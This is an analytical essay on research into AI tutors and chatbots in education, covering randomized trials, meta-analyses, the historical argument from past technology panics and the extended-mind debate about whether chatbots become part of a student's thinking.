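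Where instructors taught the same course, students with access to the assistant got final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it. Their participation in online activities, such as discussions and quizzes, was 0.90 SD lower, and they visited the course website on fewer days. Their homework scores were no better and may have been worse. The drop in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents had not been to college, as for other students. A later version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports a smaller drop of 0.29 SD, with weaker evidence, across all the courses, including those matched only with similar ones.

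#### How a tutor can do harm

Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant replaced things students already did to learn. For example, a student who asks it when an essay is due doesn't need to open the course page, where she might also have seen the week's discussion question. Students who used the assistant were also more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions, which could matter more than opening the course page less often.

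Students also used the assistant much more like a search engine than a tutor. About 74 percent of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11 percent were for practice or test preparation, and under 1 percent were for feedback on their own work. Instructors could switch the assistant to a tutoring mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two had it on at the end of the term.

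Even so, it is hard to believe that the assistant caused a loss this large. Bartanen (2026), an education professor, points out in the blog post *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15 percent of the students with access ever used it, and that about 40 percent of those used it in a single session. If the harm fell only on users, they would have had to lose an average of about 2.5 SD (0.37 divided by 0.15). A loss of that size would put an average student at the bottom of a class of 100. The MIT students who copied the most lost about half as much.

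So if the loss is real, it must have reached students who never opened the assistant. In *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, the pseudonymous political blogger L O L G O P (2026) reports that grades fell among non-users, and suggests that putting a chatbot on the course website made all AI seem permitted. These students might then have used ordinary ChatGPT, which they already knew. This is plausible, but it would mean that the trial measured the effect of making AI seem permitted more than the effect of the tutor.

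Chance is another possible explanation. The trial had 2,379 students, but the researchers randomised their instructors, and there were only 30 of them. If two or three strict markers were in the group with the assistant, its grades would be lower whatever the students had learned. Similarly, an instructor who set few online quizzes would lower the group's recorded participation. Final grades also combine exams, homework and other work, so they measure learning less directly than an unassisted test does.

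Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost, who coauthored the paper, told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, that the study had no "clear findings", and the university has put off making the assistant more widely available. The trial is good evidence that students don't benefit much from a chatbot when most of them ignore it, but weaker evidence that the chatbot lowered their grades by a third of a standard deviation.

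#### Tutors designed by the instructors

A larger trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), found learning gains among 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in subjects such as statistics, data analysis and business. The researchers, who included Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu from the Turkish trial, helped instructors design their own AI tools instead of giving everyone the same one. They randomly assigned each class to get its tool immediately or a term later.

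Many instructors built coaches that answered a question with another question, or tutors for exam practice. In eight classes, students interviewed AI characters, such as people in an imaginary company. Li and colleagues compared each class's results with those from earlier terms, using exams that students took without AI, typically on paper and under supervision. Scores rose by 0.32 SD in classes with the new tools, relative to classes still waiting for theirs. Unlike at Maryland, student participation did not detectably change.

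The plausible range for the gain is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59 standard deviations. Instructors may also have thought harder about the rest of a course after designing something for it, which could have helped students whether or not they used the AI. Use was uneven here too. One professor said "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once". Another rewrote the instructions several times, but the chatbot kept giving answers away.

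Li and colleagues credit the freedom they gave instructors, but Maryland's instructors could also choose their materials and settings. The two groups differed more in how they used that freedom. Most of Li's instructors made students attempt problems and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer, while nearly all of Maryland's left their assistant in the mode that answers directly. This fits the distinction between using AI as a tutor and outsourcing work to it, but the two trials also differed in subjects, tests and how much support instructors received. Li's trial was too small to show which designs worked.

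### Averages over many trials

Researchers often combine conflicting trials in a meta-analysis. In the most optimistic one, from 2025, Wang and Fan concluded that ChatGPT had "a large positive impact on improving learning performance", with an average effect of 0.867. Their unit is nearly the same as an SD, so a gain of that size would lift an average student to about 19th place in a class of 100. Few education programmes come near it. In 747 randomized trials of other ways to improve schooling, the median effect was 0.10 SD, according to a review that Contractor and Reyes cite.

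The journal retracted the meta-analysis in April 2026. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* had identified numerous mistakes in the figures that Wang and Fan took from the original studies, inconsistent reporting, and problems in the analysis. The critics wrote to Wang and Fan, and when two weeks of correspondence settled nothing, they urged the editors to consider retraction.

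#### How assisted work inflates an average

A meta-analysis can copy every figure correctly and still be badly wrong if it counts assisted work as learning. In the trial that taught Python to young beginners, those with an AI model were 1.67 SD ahead of the others during training but scored about the same on the test afterwards. A reviewer who records the first result under "learning performance" would report one of the largest gains in education from a trial that found no clear effect on learning.

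Suppose five trials each find a gain of 0.1 SD on an unassisted test. For two of them, a reviewer instead records students' scores on work they did with the chatbot, which are 1.5 SD higher than those of students without it. The reviewer's average is then 0.66 SD (three times 0.1 plus two times 1.5, divided by five) instead of 0.1 SD.

Adding more trials doesn't correct this, because the mistakes nearly all go in the same direction. AI usually improves the work that students do with it, so a reviewer who confuses the two kinds of score will almost always overstate the effect. With 50 trials instead of five, the average would be just as wrong but would look more precise.

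#### An average of unassisted tests

Contractor and Reyes avoided this in their comparison by counting only tests that students took without AI. They included only studies with at least 50 participants, random assignment and a comparison group that had neither AI nor a special alternative such as a human tutor. They found 14 such studies besides their own. The average gain was 0.19 SD, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29. This is less than a quarter of Wang and Fan's figure, but larger than the effect of most education programmes. Structured human tutoring averages 0.29 SD.

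The average of 0.19 SD fairly answers only the narrow question of whether students in experiments tend to learn more when researchers give them some form of AI. The tools varied widely, and some students did worse, as the Turkish students with the plain chatbot did. The rules for including studies also exclude the loss among working programmers, who weren't students, the Harvard physics gain, because that trial compared the tutor with an especially good kind of lesson, and the Chinese school records, because students weren't randomly assigned to use AI. The average is therefore compatible with a large loss among students who choose for themselves how to use a chatbot at home.

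#### The Stanford reviews

The Stanford team collects papers on AI in education and picks out those that can show cause and effect, but doesn't average their results. Its March 2026 review included 20 such studies, which suggested that some tools improve students' work while they're available, with mixed results once they're taken away.

For the November update, Walker and colleagues considered 868 new papers. A language model screened them, and researchers then checked the 97 most promising. They accepted 32, bringing the total to 52 studies out of 1,686 papers. Five of the new studies of tools for students took place in American schools, up from none in March, but most of the new research was on college students.

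Research suggests that AI is better for learning when students use it for support than when they use it to produce work, although neither use improves learning consistently. Several studies found that AI tutors and study tools improved learning, but several others found that they worked no better than ordinary practice materials. In one German study, students in grades 7 to 9 learned about as much from a standard chatbot as from one with added prompts about motivation and study strategies. Labels such as "AI tutor" are therefore a poor guide to what a tool will do for a student.

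There is still little evidence about whether AI help builds lasting skill. Some American studies found gains that lasted three days to a week, and Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether such gains last longer. A gain can fail to carry over even within one term. In a large online course in Turkey, personal AI messages with feedback and study advice modestly improved students' midterm results but made no clear difference to their final exam scores.

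## Two reasons not to worry: past false alarms, and tools as part of the mind

The trials and school records suggest that students who hand their work to AI often learn less, but some people doubt that this matters much. They argue that earlier generations worried about writing, print and calculators, and education survived. They also argue that a tool a person always has with her becomes part of her mind, so what she could do without it doesn't matter.

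### The argument from past false alarms

The historical argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People feared that writing, print and calculators would weaken minds.
2. Those fears proved wrong.
3. Generative AI is the same kind of tool.
4. So the fear about generative AI is probably wrong too.

In *Mind Over Mass Media*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) made a well-known version of the false-alarm argument in response to worries about Google, Twitter and PowerPoint. He writes that new media have always caused moral panics, which often fail simple checks against reality. In the 1950s, critics blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency while crime was falling to record lows. IQ scores rose throughout the decades of television and rock videos. Scientists in 2010 were never far from their email and kept making discoveries.

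These checks could reveal a catastrophe but not a moderate loss, because many other things affect crime, IQ and science. IQ scores might have risen faster without television, for example. Many of the scientists had trained before email was common, so their success is little evidence about students who have a machine do the exercises from the start.

Pinker's better argument is that practice has very specific effects. People who train at one thing get better at it and at "almost nothing else", as the experiments on memorising digits and poetry also suggested. But this also means that a student who never plans an essay can't count on her other schoolwork to teach her how. Pinker adds that habits of deep reflection don't come naturally, and people have to acquire them at universities and keep them up. Someone could agree with all of this, be relaxed about Google, and still want students to write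 their own essays.

The psychologist Amy Orben explains in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) why such alarms keep coming back. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 a paediatrician, Mary Preston, concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and compared them to alcoholics. In Orben's account, the public becomes worried about a new technology, and politicians respond by asking scientists for answers. The scientists have no theory that carries over from the last technology, so they start almost from scratch. Before they get far, a newer technology arrives and people worry about that instead.

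So the worry about radio faded without anyone showing it was wrong. Something similar seems to have happened with Wikipedia. A post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes the past debate over whether students should use it. The writer no longer hears the question discussed, but doesn't know whether or how it was resolved.

Orben thinks new technologies have more in common with old ones than people notice, which supports the third premise. But she also thinks it is only a matter of time before someone invents a harmful technology. Most of her examples are things children did for fun, and people worried about violence and addiction, so the examples provide little evidence about a tool that does schoolwork.

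### Whether the old fears were wrong

Defenders of the false-alarm argument often rely on lists of old quotations. *Thinking tools versus thinking* (2026), a post on the philosopher Stephen Hicks's website, claims that people feared "pretty much every new information tool" before AI. It quotes a teacher at a 1986 protest who called children hooked on calculators "calcuholics", and a 1985 warning that people will "adore the technologies that undo their capacities to think". The 1985 line comes from the American media critic Neil Postman, who was describing what the novelist Aldous Huxley feared. A 1990 line on the list is also Postman's, and in it he was mocking the promise that computers would make people better, so the list contains fewer separate warnings than it seems to. The older complaints are also weak evidence, since many critics of print worried about errors and indecent poetry,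 not memory.

Some of the old fears were partly right, since writing displaced skills such as oral composition even if it didn't weaken memory in general. Someone who says the fear of writing "proved wrong" may only mean that writing was worth the loss.

Postman's *Technopoly* (1992) uses the story of Thamus to argue that every technology is both a burden and a blessing. He thinks the king was right that writing would damage memory and create false wisdom, which he says is demonstrable, but wrong to see it only as a burden. He admits that people accuse him of being just as one-sided, and thinks that if one has to err, it is better to err towards the king's scepticism. The evidence on general memory doesn't support his claim that writing damages it, but the rest of his argument can stand without that claim.

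Postman also thinks that new tools change what old words mean without anyone noticing, so that people who write a lot down may start to call that "memory". In much the same way, some reviewers of research on AI have counted work that students did with a chatbot as "learning". Postman is less convincing when he says that the structure of a technology largely determines how people use it. In the Turkish trial, the same model harmed students' learning when it gave answers but not when it gave hints. But he has a point about defaults, because nearly all instructors at the University of Maryland left their assistant in the mode that answers directly.

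#### Fears that changed the outcome

A fear can also look foolish afterwards because people acted on it. Bronwen Everill's *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math* (2025) describes how this happened with calculators. The price of a basic model fell from hundreds of dollars to as little as $8 by 1976, and schools had to work out what to do about them. Even a Cincinnati teacher who liked calculators wanted to keep them out of class until junior high school, so that they wouldn't replace learning basic computation. Teachers kept asking for training in when to use them.

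Texas Instruments worked with teachers on lessons and training materials for its graphing calculators, and found that teachers didn't want the calculators to become more powerful as fast as computers did. Its TI-84 Plus has hardly changed since 2004, and schools allow it in exams partly because it can't do what a phone can.

Most of the studies that found little harm from calculators were of classes where teachers also taught arithmetic on paper. Children may have kept their arithmetic skills partly because adults feared they would lose them, so these studies don't show that the fear was unfounded.

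#### Tools that didn't last

Everill also objects that the usual examples suffer from *survivorship bias*, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Suppose people raise alarms about 20 new tools. Twelve prove harmless and stay in use, while eight do harm and people drop them. Someone looking back 50 years later will see only the 12 harmless tools still in use, and may conclude that such fears are always wrong, even though they were right about the other eight.

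The critic Michael Sacasas makes a similar complaint in *Borg Complex Case Files 2* (The Frailest Thing, 2013). He thinks people who use history to dismiss worries have Chicken Little in mind, when the boy who cried wolf is the better comparison, because "the wolf sometimes shows up." He adds that people remember the technologies that succeeded and forget the ones that failed after being called inevitable.

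Schools can withdraw a tool after paying for it, and classroom laptops may become an example. According to a New York Times article quoted by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, schools in North Carolina, Virginia, Maryland and Michigan that once bought a device for every student are reconsidering how heavily they use the devices. This doesn't prove that laptops harmed learning, just as the continued use of calculators doesn't prove that calculators did no harm.

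It is hard to say how much survivorship bias distorts the argument, because nobody has a full list of the tools people worried about. Many alarms about drugs and pesticides were right, but harm from a drug is easier to see than harm from a teaching aid. Schools may also have kept some slightly harmful tools because nobody measured the harm.

### Whether AI is the same kind of tool

There is a good case that the worry about AI resembles these earlier false alarms. Each generation of critics thought the new tool did the part of the work that mattered. To a teacher in 1975, arithmetic was a large part of what mathematics lessons were for, and a calculator did it perfectly. Scientific American quotes a professor from that period who asked what students would do "when the battery runs out", and calls the parallel with today easy to see. Children also used calculators for homework whether or not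 schools approved. An administrator in Princeton warned in 1976 that schools couldn't ignore calculators, "because the kid has them anyway".

Students could copy work or pay someone to write an essay long before AI. Schools responded by giving more weight to supervised exams, and they could do that again. There are also signs that people are adapting. In the Chinese county, the exam loss after five months of AI use was smaller for students who started later. In several trials students learned more with AI, which would be surprising if it only replaced thinking.

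The main difference is that a chatbot can do the whole assignment, while a calculator carries out only the step its user has chosen. John Egsgard, president of the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, said in 1977 that "You need the basics to make the calculator do what you want it to". A student with a chatbot doesn't need to know the basics, or even the topic. Everill thinks the comparison with calculators is strained for this reason, and because companies market AI tools specifically for doing homework.

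The argument also loses much of its force now that researchers have studied AI directly, because past alarms mainly help us judge a new one before there is evidence about it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that only one in five past alarms was right, so the odds that this one is right start at 1 to 4. Suppose also that results like those from Turkey and China are eight times as likely if handing homework to AI harms learning as they are if it doesn't. Multiplying 1 to 4 by 8 gives odds of 2 to 1, so the alarm would now probably be right. Someone who trusts the studies less would use a smaller multiplier.

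It would be just as hasty to conclude that Thamus was right. Marinaccio (2026) concedes that the king's prediction may have been premature about writing, but argues that AI "thoroughly vindicates" it. The exam losses are a reason to worry about students' skills, but Thamus predicted general forgetfulness, which no trial of AI has tested, and false wisdom, on which the results are mixed.

Even people who find the historical argument persuasive may not want to wait and see. Orben cites the British writer David Collingridge, who observed that by the time a technology's bad effects are obvious, society has adjusted to it and controlling it is difficult and expensive. He therefore recommended choices that are easy to reverse. A school district can reverse a one-year moratorium more easily than a curriculum rebuilt around chatbots, though the moratorium also deprives students of any help that would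 have taught them something.

### Otto's notebook

In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Mentally rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while choosing and pressing the rotate button takes about 300. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not just to move it into place. *The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues that pressing the button is then part of the player's thinking. Their principle is that if we would call a process thinking when it happens inside someone's head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

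Clark and Chalmers then make a bolder claim, that a person's beliefs can be stored outside the head. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. They argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because something is a belief if it plays the right part in guiding a person's actions, wherever it is stored.

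If they are right, the king's contrast between memory and reminders doesn't hold for Otto, because his reminders are his memory. A defender of AI could go a step further and say that a student who always has a chatbot hasn't lost the ability to solve equations, since the ability belongs to her and the chatbot together. Clark and Chalmers didn't draw this conclusion about schoolwork, and the notebook has to meet four conditions before they count it as part of Otto's mind:

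1. It is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth condition is necessary, but think the first three are crucial. They thought the internet would probably fail several of the conditions, except for someone who was trusting, good with computers and unusually dependent on them. Few people fit that description in 1998, but many 15-year-olds do now.

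#### Objections to the extended mind

One objection is that a mind should consist of what a person can bring to any situation, and a notebook is too easily lost. Clark and Chalmers have some sympathy with this, but reply that what matters is reliable access, and that Inga's access to her memory isn't perfectly reliable either, since sleep or drinking too much can interrupt it. Otto also has to read his notes, while Inga simply remembers, but Clark and Chalmers think this is only a difference in how retrieving the information feels.

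Other critics accept part of the theory. The philosopher Brie Gertler distinguishes the claim that a calculator someone always carries can be part of their thinking from the claim that their beliefs can lie outside their brain, which she considers more contentious. The first claim matters more for homework, because teachers set equations to develop a skill rather than to record beliefs.

Parthemore calls another worry *cognitive bloat*: once a notebook counts as part of the mind, it becomes hard to say what doesn't. Seneca's Sabinus, who bought slaves to know Homer for him, is an awkward case. Clark and Chalmers allow that one person can hold another's beliefs, and mention a basketball coach whose wife remembered people's names for him. Sabinus trusted his slaves and had them at hand at dinner, so by the first three conditions he might partly have known Homer there. The fourth condition would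 rule this out, since he had never learned the lines himself. That is a reason to think Clark and Chalmers should have insisted on it.

A chatbot's answer to a new question fails the fourth condition in the same way. Otto wrote down the museum's address after learning it, but a student who asks for an essay on the causes of a war gets conclusions she has never considered.

#### Trusting a chatbot as Otto trusts his notebook

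The third condition is the hardest to apply to AI. Otto can safely accept what is in his notebook because he wrote it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that automatic acceptance is the main mistake people make when working with AI, so somebody who uses a chatbot well is consulting it, not extending her mind. *Psychological predictors of continued ChatGPT use among university students* points out that students can't tell whether a text is accurate from its fluency, so their reliance on ChatGPT depends on whether they trust it. The students who treat ChatGPT most like Otto's notebook are therefore the ones who check it least.

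*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers the idea of an "AI extender", proposed by José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold in 2019, which doesn't require users to accept the tool's output automatically. Such a tool is more capable than a notebook and adapts to its user. The user may lose the ability it extends, come to depend on it or be manipulated through it. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a new category for writing and drawing with generative AI, between forming an intention and extending the mind. It also lists a decline in creativity among the risks.

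Clark returned to the subject in a 2025 article on generative AI. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argues that AI systems can in principle be parts of an extended mind, but that people need "extended cognitive hygiene", habits of criticism that ensure that handing over work improves their thinking instead of degrading it. In *ChatGPT, extended* (2025), Smart, Clowes and Clark conclude that a chatbot that looks things up in a database of Clark's writings doesn't have an extended mind of its own.

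Clark also says, in a passage quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, that the living organism remains "the core and currently the most active element" in extended thinking. This is true of a Tetris player pressing a button and a student arguing with a chatbot about her draft. But a student who pastes in the question and hands in the reply is the least active part of the process, so it is hard to call the result an extension of her thinking.

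Even if a chatbot became part of a student's mind, depending on it could still be harmful. Clark and Chalmers say that taking away the external part lowers what the whole system can do, just as removing part of a brain would. On their view, a student who couldn't get online would lose some mental ability. According to New Scientist, Clark worries that people who rely on generative AI would be vulnerable if the service became unavailable, although he considers relying on outside tools neither good nor bad in itself.

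#### What schools may take away

Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) develops this into a claim about *cognitive liberty*, the right to control one's own thinking. On this view, when AI is part of how someone thinks, restricting the AI restricts their thinking. School bans on AI and closed-book exams might then be like taking away Otto's notebook.

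The comparison is weak for most students. Otto uses his notebook because he has lost an ability, and nobody expects him to regain it by practising. A 13-year-old is in school to acquire abilities she doesn't have yet, and an hour without the chatbot gives her a chance to practise. The comparison is much stronger for a student with a disability who relies on software to read or write, and a school should treat that student differently.

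*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* also argues that users are often in a better position than institutions to judge whether AI extends their thinking or makes them harmfully dependent. Users certainly know more about what they do with it. But the Turkish students who learned less didn't notice, and neither did the Middlebury students who learned more. Both groups would have needed a test without the tool to find out, because they couldn't tell by reflecting.

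### Which unaided skills are worth keeping

Nobody needs every skill that a machine can replace. Few people regret that they can't do long division with seven-digit numbers. There are at least four reasons to stay able to do something without a tool, and better tools would weaken only some of them.

| Reason to keep a skill | Example | If the tool were always right and always available |
|---|---|---|
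| To check the tool | Estimating an answer before accepting it | Mostly disappears for the student, but someone must still establish that the tool is right |
| To learn the next thing | Handling fractions before starting algebra | Remains, if she needs to understand the next topic herself |
| To manage without the tool | Speaking in a meeting, or working through an outage | Disappears, by assumption |
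| To work out what she thinks | Deciding what to argue in an essay | Remains |

Checking often takes less skill than doing the work. A student who can't solve 3x + 7 = 25 can still put 6 into the equation and see that it works. If a chatbot tells her that 410 people need 18 buses with 38 seats each, she only has to notice that ten buses would hold 380 to see that 18 is too many. But she can't check a claim that a treaty caused a war without knowing something about the period, or judge an essay's argument if she has never tried to make one.

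As chatbots become more reliable, checking their answers becomes less necessary but also harder to keep up. The model in the Turkish trial got about half of the practice problems wrong, which an alert student might have noticed. If a chatbot is wrong only once in 100 answers, a student who asks it 20 questions a week for 40 weeks will get about eight wrong answers that look no different from the rest, and by then she will probably have stopped checking. This hardly matters for arithmetic, because calculators are so reliable that people can leave the checking to manufacturers and a few experts. The same could become true of algebra, and perhaps of much else, but it is less likely for questions on which experts disagree.

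The strongest reason for most schoolwork is that it prepares students to learn the next thing. A student who has to ask for each step in simplifying a fraction will find it hard to follow an explanation of algebra. That doesn't mean every traditional topic is a foundation for something else. Teachers would have to check which later topics depend on each skill, as they did with arithmetic when calculators arrived.

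Clark and Chalmers think children's brains develop to fit the tools that surround them as they learn, above all language. If so, children who will always have AI might do best to learn with it from the start. That may be right for a tool that stays the same, like Otto's notebook, but nobody knows what skills people will need to use the chatbots of ten years from now. General skills such as reading carefully and spotting a bad argument seem a safer preparation than skill with this year's software.

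*Managing without the tool* is the reason that has weakened most over time. The professor who worried about batteries was right about the calculators of 1975, but most people now have a calculator in their phone. Still, a nurse who must notice that a dose is ten times too high can't always stop to type a question, and few people want to consult a screen in the middle of an argument. Unlike a multiplication table, a chatbot also depends on a company that can change its price or behaviour.

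Working out what one thinks would remain a reason to write even with a perfect tool. Sacasas argues in *Re-sourcing the Mind*, an essay about chatbots and the *Phaedrus* in the newsletter The Convivial Society, that the work of putting thoughts into words produces thoughts. He had meant to write something short, but the essay grew as he wrote it. A chatbot could turn a student's half-formed opinion into good paragraphs, but she might then never discover that she disagreed with it.

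*Doom Researching* describes a scale of AI use by researchers that can also be applied to students. At one end, someone has AI find a reference or convert a unit and makes the judgments herself. Further along, she has it summarise papers she would otherwise have read. At the far end, it decides which questions matter and what to conclude. If AI were perfectly reliable, the first use would be completely safe. Reliability would not help at the far end, because a question such as whether her town should close its library depends partly on her values, and she has to work those out before anyone can give her the right answer.

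The case for this kind of work doesn't depend on proof that AI damages minds. Times Higher Education's *Invoking AI's harm to critical thinking is a weak defence for universities* is sceptical of professors who rely on such claims, but accepts that struggling with a text and building an argument from scratch are worth preserving. Similarly, people still learn to play the piano, although recordings are nearly always better than their own playing.
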